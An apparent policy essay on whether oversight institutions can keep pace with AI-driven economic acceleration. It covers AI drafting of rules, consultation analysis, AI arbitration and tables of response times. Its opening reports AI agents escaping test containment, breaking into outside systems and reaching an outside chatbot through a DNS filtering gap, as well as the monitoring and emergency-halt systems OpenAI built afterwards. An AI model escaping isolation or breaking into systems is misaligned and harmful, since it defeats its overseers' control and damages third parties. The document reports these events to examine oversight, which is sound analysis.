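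AI companies can act faster than any government because they run the computers, but OpenAI's record in 2026 shows the ability to act quickly isn't enough. In July its models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal OpenAI service the models were using became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

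In August OpenAI introduced rules requiring monitoring software to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they would have to pause the training run or test immediately (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

The system failed a month later. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).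 Under OpenAI's rule, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. It announced the pause only after disclosing other incidents on 25 September, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

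On 18 November OpenAI described a new halt system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The system cuts off the model on the servers that run it, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the servers store a job's permission to run for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If the Control Room breaks down, the most advanced models' research jobs also stop.

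That design should prevent a repeat of September's failed shutdown. With a working halt system and an immediate order, the run could have ended less than 20 minutes after the agent got out. Detecting the problem and getting a person to respond would have taken nearly all of that time. A halt system would not have helped in the Medicare case, because OpenAI did not notice the break-in while the agent was running.

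OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, so it should notice a similar break-in sooner. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose making an incident public, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. Outsiders sometimes find incidents too. In September the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed the report when it announced its pause, and the department said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

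## Using AI to speed up government and dispute resolution

Governments could also try to keep pace by using AI themselves. Language models can draft a regulation or sort thousands of letters within hours, work that often takes officials months. How much this shortens a decision cycle depends on how much of the cycle is spent on such work.

Suppose a regulation takes four years from first idea to final rule, and officials spend a tenth of that time drafting. If AI made drafting instant, the agency would save about five months and still need 43. More generally, if a stage takes up a share p of the time and AI makes it s times faster, the new procedure lasts

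1 − p + p/s

times as long as the old one. When p is 0.1, the result can't fall below 0.9, however fast the AI is. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow 12-fold during the shortened procedure instead of 16-fold. To correct a harm that doubled every year, the agency would have to act within 17 months, so it would need to cut almost two-thirds of the four years.

### Drafting rules and laws

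In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to draft its regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. The presenter at a demonstration the month before had said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing.

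The 30-day timeline was a goal, and the demonstration gave little reason to think the department could meet it. Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that binds companies. The department had also used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

The plan also stops before some of the longest stages. OSHA's silica rule took another five years after the proposal reached the White House, and a faster draft would not have shortened that period. A drafting tool also can't gather evidence from workplaces, which OSHA had to do first. A hasty draft can cause delays later, because a court can strike down a federal rule that doesn't rest on reasoned decision-making.

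The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made a much larger claim. In 2025 it announced an AI system that would cut the time for researching, drafting, evaluating and enacting laws by up to 70%, according to Telecom Review. Those stages cover nearly the whole procedure, so a 70% cut would shorten a four-year procedure to just over 14 months, within the 17-month limit. But The Express Tribune reports that the figure comes from the government's internal projections, and the system isn't finished. In November 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, still described 70% as a target and hoped to open the system to government bodies and lawmakers in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

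The system is meant to link laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, and to find gaps and suggest drafts for specialists to review. It would also track how laws work in practice. Unlike faster drafting, this tracking could shorten the recognition lag. Officials could then issue guidance or make small adjustments instead of starting work on a new law, according to a summary of the government's white paper by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

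Even if the system works, other countries might gain less from it. The UAE's cabinet and rulers make federal law, and its partly elected national council only advises them, so drafting probably takes up a larger share of the time needed to make a law than it does in Washington or Brussels. The country was also changing its laws quickly before the system existed. By January 2026 it had updated 90% of its federal legislation, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

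### Sorting public comments in Britain

British officials have used AI to analyse responses to real public consultations and compared its work with people's. When a ministry asks the public about a policy, staff or outside consultants normally read the responses and record the themes each one raises. This can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built an AI tool called Consult.

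The AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government says the tool could eventually save 75,000 days of staff time a year. With about 500 consultations a year, that would save 150 days of one person's work on each, or six weeks for a team of five, which is about 3% of a four-year procedure.

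A similar tool at the Department for Transport had processed 200,000 responses by 2025. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

Both tools seem about as consistent as people. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed how Consult had sorted responses to a consultation on disability benefits. They left its themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers agreed on 65%. But the reviewers saw Consult's choices before making their own, which may have influenced them.

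The transport evaluation gives some idea of how much this matters. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the tool scored 0.75 against people who worked separately and 0.93 against people who started from its answers. The two tests used different questions, so the influence of the AI's answers may explain only part of the gap. Working alone, the tool found only about three-quarters of the themes that human analysts found.

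### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to accept the decision of a private judge, called an arbitrator. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who argue only in writing. The parties first check that the AI has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews the AI's work, revises it if necessary and issues the decision, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

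The American Arbitration Association (2025) claims in a fact sheet that its AI arbitrator cuts the time needed to resolve cases without hearings or live witnesses by 20% to 25%. That is a modest saving for cases that should suit AI better than most. The figure can't come from completed cases, because the AI arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) says this is partly because both sides must agree to use it. A company that profits from delay, as Google did while it kept buying default placement, has little reason to agree.

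| Project | Stage it shortens | Claimed saving | Measured result | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport rules | Drafting | Ready for White House review in 30 days | None | One unpublished rule (January 2026) |
| UAE lawmaking | Research to enactment | Up to 70% | None | In development (November 2026) |
| UK Consult | Sorting responses | 75,000 staff days a year | 50,000 responses in 2 hours, plus 22 hours of checks | A few live consultations, wider use planned for 2027 |
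| UK transport tool | Sorting responses | 50% to 70% | 200,000 responses processed, saving only estimated | Pilots on live consultations (2025) |
| AI arbitrator | Analysing documents and writing the decision | 20% to 25% | None | No award by March 2026 |

### Preparing AI advisers early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse focus more on AI that improves decisions than on AI that handles paperwork. They want governments to have AI forecasters, policy advisers, tutors for politicians and tools that check arguments as people make them. They argue that this work should start before growth accelerates, because a head start of even a few months could help enormously at a crucial time.

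To use these tools, governments would have to change their purchasing and secrecy rules, because American and British civil servants who handle sensitive matters can't easily use the best models available to the public. Officials also need time to learn when to trust the tools' advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that politicians will prefer AI advisers that flatter them, as some already prefer human advisers who do.

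The UAE's experience supports the case for starting early. It announced its system in 2025 and plans to open it in 2027. An economy that doubled every year would quadruple in that time.

Some choices come too early to leave to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A more capable system built later couldn't easily restore the balance of power if the same group controlled it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some other problems can wait. They see little point in searching harder for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

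Other choices are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so both could gain from an agreement to share. Once either had won, it would have no reason to sign. Slow steps, such as negotiating treaties and replacing officials, also have to begin before the acceleration does.

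MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest shortening the recognition lag by agreeing in advance on a sign that the acceleration has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without such a sign, each step might seem too small to justify a response.

### Signing what nobody has checked

All of these projects leave the final decision to a person, but this is a weak safeguard if the person can't check the work. Experts spent 22 hours on the water review, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they presumably checked only a sample. A Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitration award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when a text contains no glaring errors.

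Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

If every department used the same AI model, the same mistake could appear in hundreds of rules. Ministers already sign documents they haven't checked line by line, but they rely on staff they can question, and different employees tend to make different mistakes.

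Checking a sample works well for finding common patterns. If one response in 20 raises a theme, a person who reads 59 responses at random has a 95% chance of seeing it, whether the consultation drew 1,000 responses or 100,000. Sampling is a poor way to check a pipeline safety rule, because one missing sentence can cause an explosion and reading the other pages won't reveal it.

### Laws that nobody debated

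Even a faultless law might lack legitimacy if no person had thought it through. People accept laws they dislike partly because their representatives debated them and can be voted out. American agencies also have to explain their rules, in a preamble that answers the public's comments. The presenter at the Department of Transportation dismissed most of the text in these preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could write. But if Gemini writes the reasons after officials have chosen a rule, the public can't tell whether anyone weighed the objections.

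Legislators sometimes vote on bills they haven't read, as the House did in 1933, so AI would be replacing an already imperfect process and could even improve on it. The British transport tool, for example, processes every response to a large consultation, while human analysts sometimes read only a sample. The law would be better considered if officials spent the time they saved debating the policy, but a 30-day target leaves them little time to do so.

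### Companies and campaigners can use AI too

AI also makes it easier to file comments, appeals and lawsuits. In the earlier example of a judge who can decide 100 cases a year and receives 80, a case takes 18 days on average. If AI helps the judge decide 110 cases but also helps people file 100, the average doubles to 37 days, even though the judge works faster. If AI instead raised both the judge's capacity and the number of cases by a quarter, the average would fall to 15 days.

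Consultations can also be flooded with AI-written responses. The evaluation of Consult treats the ranking of themes as more important than the exact counts, because the most common themes shape how officials interpret the results. A company could push its favourite theme to the top by submitting 10,000 differently worded responses, and Consult's counts would still be correct. Officials can guard against this by verifying who sent each response and by judging arguments on their merits rather than on how often they appear, but identity checks may discourage some real people from responding.

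### Relying on the companies under oversight

Governments would have to buy much of this AI from companies they oversee. The US Department of Transportation regulates driverless taxis, including those run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. The British transport tool also uses Gemini, according to Google. This doesn't show that Google has influenced a rule, but a slight bias in the drafting would be hard to detect.

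Building an alternative is also hard to justify when a commercial product is available. The UK government made its own AI assistant, Redbox, which 5,330 officials used at its peak. It stopped developing Redbox after large technology companies began offering similar tools, often under contracts the government already had.

A model can also become unavailable overnight, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. A ministry abroad that had built its procedures around Fable would have had to return to manual work.

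Governments can reduce this dependence by testing several companies' models on the same tasks and keeping a freely downloadable model on their own computers as a backup. The British team has published Consult's code, so outsiders can inspect how it works. These precautions cost money, and the backup might be slower or less capable, but it would be better than having no tool during an emergency.

### How much people still decide

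People keep the most control when they make each decision with AI's help and have time to examine its advice. But the process can then move only as fast as they do. An agency whose lawyers can properly review 20 rules a year gains little from software that can draft 2,000.

People can instead set limits and let AI decide within them, much as exchanges let software pause trading when a price leaves a fixed band. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. Officials would still write the conditions for a licence and could change them, but they would no longer judge each application. She acknowledged that applicants would therefore need to know who was responsible and how to challenge a mistake. This arrangement almost eliminates the decision lag for routine cases, but it doesn't reduce the lag for cases that officials didn't foresee when they wrote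 the conditions. Officials also still have to notice when the conditions no longer fit.

The UAE has since tightened its rules with a decree-law that requires human review of AI-generated decisions and doesn't let AI systems take over the powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). If officials had to review every licence before it took effect, applicants would again have to wait for them. Reviewing licences afterwards would be faster, but mistaken ones would take effect before anyone checked them.

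In January 2026, Justin Ubert, a technology official at the US Department of Transportation, predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". This is closest to reviewing the AI's decisions afterwards. People could still measure how well the AI worked, correct mistakes and switch it off, but only after its decisions had affected someone.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions in a year, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers check 1,000. They find about 20 of the 200 mistakes. After three doublings, the system makes 80,000 decisions and 1,600 mistakes, and the reviewers, still checking 1,000, find about 20. They can still tell from this sample whether the error rate is rising. But about 1,580 wrong decisions now stand unless the people affected appeal, up from about 180.

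## Which oversight functions fail first as the doubling time shrinks

The responses described so far took from a few seconds to nearly eight years. The table compares nine of them. A dagger (†) marks a response that took longer than 1.44 doubling times, which is too slow to steer a harm growing as fast as the economy. The last column gives the shortest doubling time at which each response would still be fast enough, which is the response's duration multiplied by 0.69.

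| Response | Duration | Growth if output doubles in 23 years | In 2.6 years | In 1 year | In 6 weeks | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average OSHA standard | 93 months | 1.26-fold | 7.6-fold † | 215-fold † | Over 100-fold † | 5.4 years |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 months | 1.22-fold | 5.7-fold † | 98-fold † | Over 100-fold † | 4.6 years |
| Google search case, filing to final judgment | 61.5 months | 1.16-fold | 3.8-fold † | 35-fold † | Over 100-fold † | 3.6 years |
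| Ferry door amendment, accident to effect | 31.5 months | 1.08-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.2-fold † | Over 100-fold † | 22 months |
| Average EU law, first reading | 17 months | 1.04-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold | Over 100-fold † | 12 months |
| FDA's review of the vaccine | 21 days | 1.002-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.04-fold | 1.4-fold | 15 days |
| Rescue law of 2008, request to law | 13 days | 1.001-fold | 1.01-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.2-fold | 9 days |
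| Commerce Department's order against Anthropic | About 1 day | None | 1.001-fold | 1.002-fold | 1.02-fold | 17 hours |
| Pause in E-Mini trading | Seconds | None | None | None | None | Seconds |

The functions in the top rows fail well before growth becomes explosive. A doubling time of 5.4 years means growth of about 14% a year, less than half the 30% threshold. In Binder's model, the first doubling of electricity output takes four years, which is already too short to finish an average OSHA standard or a law that takes as long as the AI Act.

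The durations start and stop at different points. The average EU law has no dagger at yearly doubling only because the count stops when lawmakers agree, before anyone has to comply. The rescue law passed 13 days after the Treasury requested it, but 14 months after lending markets seized up. The lower rows therefore show how fast an institution can act once someone has decided it must.

A response that is too slow to steer events can also be useful. A rule requiring warning lights on every ferry applies to however many ferries there are when it takes effect. It would have prevented more accidents if it had taken effect earlier, but it doesn't need to be revised each year as the number of ferries changes.

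### Late and rough statistics

Overseers also need timely information, and official statistics are delayed. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first estimate of GDP for July to September 2026 on 29 October, the date of Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). That was only four weeks after the quarter ended, but the figure is an average over three months centred on mid-August. If output had been doubling every year, it would have been about 15% above that average on publication day. If it had been doubling every six weeks, it would have been more than three times the average.

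BEA first estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. By 25 November it had raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because it revised investment and consumer spending upwards (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). A regulator trying to follow the trend needs an accurate growth rate, and this estimate rose by about a quarter in four weeks.

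Economists shorten the wait with nowcasts, which estimate current growth from data that arrive sooner. Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) reports the Atlanta Fed's nowcast of 4.7% growth in consumer spending and private fixed investment combined. The nowcast was close to BEA's first estimate of 4.9%, published the next day, but both were about a percentage point below BEA's second estimate of 5.8%.

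The nowcast for growth in equipment investment was 20.9%, up from 13.4% the quarter before. At that pace, equipment investment would double in under four years, while GDP would take 16 to 21. A single quarter's rate seldom lasts, but a regulator watching only GDP could miss the part of the economy that is growing fastest. The AI boom is hard to see in GDP partly because much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP subtracts imports.

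Statistics can also stop altogether. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed the first estimate of third-quarter GDP until 23 December, 12 weeks after the quarter ended, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025).

Detailed figures take years to produce. For its annual update in September 2026, BEA planned to use tax returns from 2023 because not even preliminary data for 2024 would be ready (*Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2026). BEA published the detailed input-output tables that Binder used in September 2023, but they describe 2017. In an economy that doubled every year, output would have grown about 76-fold between the middle of 2017 and the tables' publication. BEA updates a simpler set of tables every September, but with less comprehensive data.

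A government would learn within weeks that the economy was growing very fast, but it might take years to learn in detail which industries had come to depend on which others. It would need that information to judge, for example, what else would stop if it closed a dangerous chemical plant.

### An order of failure

If institutions kept their present pace and harms grew with the economy, writing detailed rules would fail first. OSHA's standards and the AI Act would be too slow at doubling times of about five years. Consensus standards would do little better. The AI Act's first finished standard took 41 months, which would be too slow once output doubled in less than 2.4 years. Litigation would become too slow at a doubling time of about 3.6 years. Treaty amendments adopted by tacit acceptance could keep up until output doubled in under two years, and ordinary EU laws until it doubled in about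 one year.

Enforcement keeps working at shorter doubling times when the duty already exists. The first fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act came after 13 months, which is soon enough if the economy takes at least nine months to double. OSHA can enforce a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In an example from GAO, OSHA cited a large retailer in 2009 after holiday crowds crushed a worker to death, without first spending years writing a standard on crowds.

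Orders under delegated power can cope with doubling times of days, and automatic triggers can cope with doubling times of seconds. But a trigger works only for a harm that somebody foresaw and described correctly. In the flash crash, the E-Mini's pause worked, but the market-wide circuit breakers never triggered.

Monitoring weakens differently, because it depends more on the number of inspectors than on how quickly each one works. US mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. If the number of mines doubled every year and the number of inspectors stayed the same, after three years each mine would get one visit every four years, and a dangerous mine could operate for years before an inspector saw it.

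Several cases don't fit this order. OSHA has delegated power but is the slowest in the table. It has to prove that a general rule is necessary and affordable across whole industries, whereas the Commerce Department sent one letter to one company. Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed the banking law of 1933 in a day, and the EU amended the AI Act in eight months.

The amount of new evidence and agreement a decision requires therefore predicts its speed better than which institution makes it. The same European bodies had to agree on the AI Act and its amendment, but the amendment, which mainly moved dates, took less time. If this explanation is right, oversight would fail first on unfamiliar harms, even in a government with strong emergency powers. Nine cases can't establish it, though, particularly since most of the fast ones were obvious emergencies.

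### How prior approval gives way

An activity that needs approval can't grow while it waits, so in principle a slow licensing office is as safe in an economy that doubles every year as it is today.

A company that has to wait for permission to expand loses far more when the economy is growing quickly. Suppose two companies are the same size and one has to wait a year while the other grows with the economy. At 3% growth, the rival ends the year 3% larger. If the economy doubles every year, the rival ends the year twice as large, and after a three-year wait it is eight times as large. The faster the economy grows, the more a company gains by avoiding the permission requirement or persuading politicians to remove it.

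Companies can bypass approval by moving to a more permissive place, as Binder expects, or by using an exemption, such as the one in the AI Act for designs already on sale before the deadline.

A government can also waive or postpone approval, as the EU did with its checks on high-risk AI. The requirement then stays in the law but does not delay or block anything.

Finally, applications can overwhelm the reviewers. If the number of applications doubles every year and the staff doesn't grow, an office can let the queue lengthen or spend less time on each case. To keep up, an office that now spends 40 hours on each application would have to spend only five after three years. It would still meet its deadlines and issue the same certificates, so outsiders might not notice the change, which is much harder to see than a move abroad or a postponed law.

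Once approval fails, regulators have to correct harms after they occur, and are again subject to the 1.44 limit. They may be badly prepared for this if they have relied on approval and built little capacity to inspect or enforce.

### Speed gained by dropping review

Some of the fastest responses were fast partly because officials skipped a check on their own decisions. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic did not go through interagency review. The House voted on the banking bill of 1933 before the text was in print.

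The European Ombudsman investigated three urgent proposals by the European Commission, on corporate sustainability rules, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had skipped steps such as impact assessments and public consultations. Consultation between its departments normally takes ten days, or 48 hours on a fast track. ESG Today's *EU Watchdog Says Commission Failed to Follow Procedures in Cutting Sustainability Reporting* reports that the departments had less than 24 hours for the sustainability proposal, between a Friday night and a Saturday night.

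The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration. She said some principles of good lawmaking "cannot be compromised even for the sake of urgency", as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings in Commission's drafting of three pieces*. A consultation she criticised had lasted less than a day. The Commission responded in February, about three months after she announced her findings in November 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*.

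Cutting that consultation from ten days to one would hardly matter even in an economy that doubled every year, which would grow by less than 2% in the nine days saved. With a doubling every six weeks, it would grow by 16%, and there would be a better case for hurrying. Officials in a fast economy may shorten checks like this one because they are easy to shorten, even though most of the delay comes from evidence and negotiation.

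Court review is slower. The Supreme Court suspended OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule 69 days after its publication. That is quick for a court, but an economy that doubled every six weeks would more than triple in that time. The government lifted the Anthropic order after 18 days, before any court had decided whether it was legal.

*Who Controls Constitutional Time?*, a legal essay, describes the resulting dilemma for judges. If they wait for the full argument, they may rule only after society has reorganised around the disputed policy. If they step in early, they risk losing the deliberation and reasoned explanation that give their rulings authority. The essay's example is the Supreme Court's decision to block the Clean Power Plan, a federal climate rule, before lower courts had finished reviewing it.

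Review may therefore fail before the power to act does. A government could shut down an AI company within a day, but nobody could establish whether that was right soon enough for the answer to be useful. One remedy is to let emergency orders expire unless another body confirms them. Under the draft AI treaty, for example, a change to the computing limit lapses after 30 days unless it is confirmed. The confirming body still needs time and information, but the order ends if that body does nothing. *Legislation, Fast and Slow* (Müller, 2025) similarly proposes letting German parliamentary majorities speed up legislation, with safeguards for participation and transparency.

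Governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did that work, Binder argues, any state could come to resemble an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the public. Courts and auditors would then have less political support, and faster review wouldn't restore it.

### Does acceleration favour executives?

In 2002 the political scientist William Scheuerman argued in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* that a faster economy shifts power from legislatures to presidents and ministers. People have long regarded the executive as the branch best able to act quickly. If economic change keeps requiring quick action, the executive will tend to be the branch that takes it, which also gives it the chance to reinterpret the rules that limit its own power.

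In his account, events overtake legislatures that debate at length, but legislatures that hurry give up the careful deliberation among many viewpoints that justifies their authority. Franklin Roosevelt had a similar reason for not seeking a constitutional amendment to secure the New Deal, saying the country could no longer afford "the luxury of twenty-year lags".

Scheuerman acknowledged that only systematic research could show whether acceleration has this effect. He also objected that modern executives consist of many competing agencies and can be very slow, while legislative debate no longer has to wait for representatives to travel for days or for letters to arrive. If both points are right, the belief that only executives are fast may be causing some of the damage.

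Later evidence also suggests that legislatures can adapt. *Demokratie unter Zeitdruck?* (2016) found that the German parliament sped up its lawmaking between 1990 and 2013, but found no sign that the other bodies involved had done the same. Despite the pandemic, the European Parliament adopted 176 laws between the 2019 election and the end of 2021. That was 24 more than in the same part of the previous term, though a batch of 41 sectoral proposals may explain the increase. Negotiators who met remotely also found it harder to build trust.

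*COVID-19 and Legislative Activity* (Waismel-Manor, Bar-Siman-Tov and colleagues, 2020) compared legislatures in 159 countries early in the pandemic and found that countries with worse outbreaks were no more likely to close or restrict them. A later version of the study, *Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?*, suggests that the health risk may have served as an excuse for silencing legislatures. If so, a need for speed doesn't by itself shift power away from legislatures, and political leaders have some choice about whether that happens.

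None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at even 14% a year. The American cases support Scheuerman on emergencies, since Congress gave the executive most of what it asked for in 1933 and 2008. But OSHA is also part of the executive. Within the executive, acceleration would probably favour the officials who need the fewest approvals and the least evidence, such as those who can issue an order by letter, over the agencies that write detailed rules.

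### Which delays the faster methods cut

The methods that shortened response times can be sorted by the lag they reduce.

| Lag | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Early estimates, continuous monitoring, compulsory reports | GDP nowcasts, alerts about AI agents within minutes, New York's 72-hour deadline |
| Decision | Delegated power, automatic triggers, silence as consent, default rules, early negotiation | Deposit guarantee of 2023, trading pauses, SOLAS amendments, hazardous waste bans, EU trilogues |
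| Implementation | Work done before the decision, central shutdown systems | Vaccine doses made during the trial, OpenAI's 35-second halt |
| Effect | Almost none | |

Most of the methods reduce the decision lag. In trilogues, for example, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law before the formal votes. In the 2019–2024 term, the institutions held 973 trilogues and adopted 86% of proposals at first reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). Laws agreed at that stage still took 17 months on average. Some experts also told GAO that Congress should let OSHA update a group of outdated health standards together, relying on industry standards instead of analysing each hazard separately.

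Recognizing a harm is harder to speed up, because early estimates and reporting deadlines help only after the harm has left a trace that people know how to look for. Neither would have revealed silicosis ten years before workers fell ill.

The effect lag has hardly changed. Governments can now tighten the ozone treaty in little more than a year, but the ozone layer will still take decades to recover. Trading pauses and model shutdowns work at once, but only because they stop an activity completely. A milder measure that takes 18 months to work is too slow to control a harm that doubles every year, even if officials decide on it instantly.

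Fast growth shortens the effect lag of safety rules that apply only to new machines. If old machines never wear out, about one machine in 12 would meet such a rule after three years of 3% annual growth. If the number of machines doubled every year, seven in eight would meet it by then. The old machines would still injure as many people as before, and growth would not remove dust already in workers' lungs.
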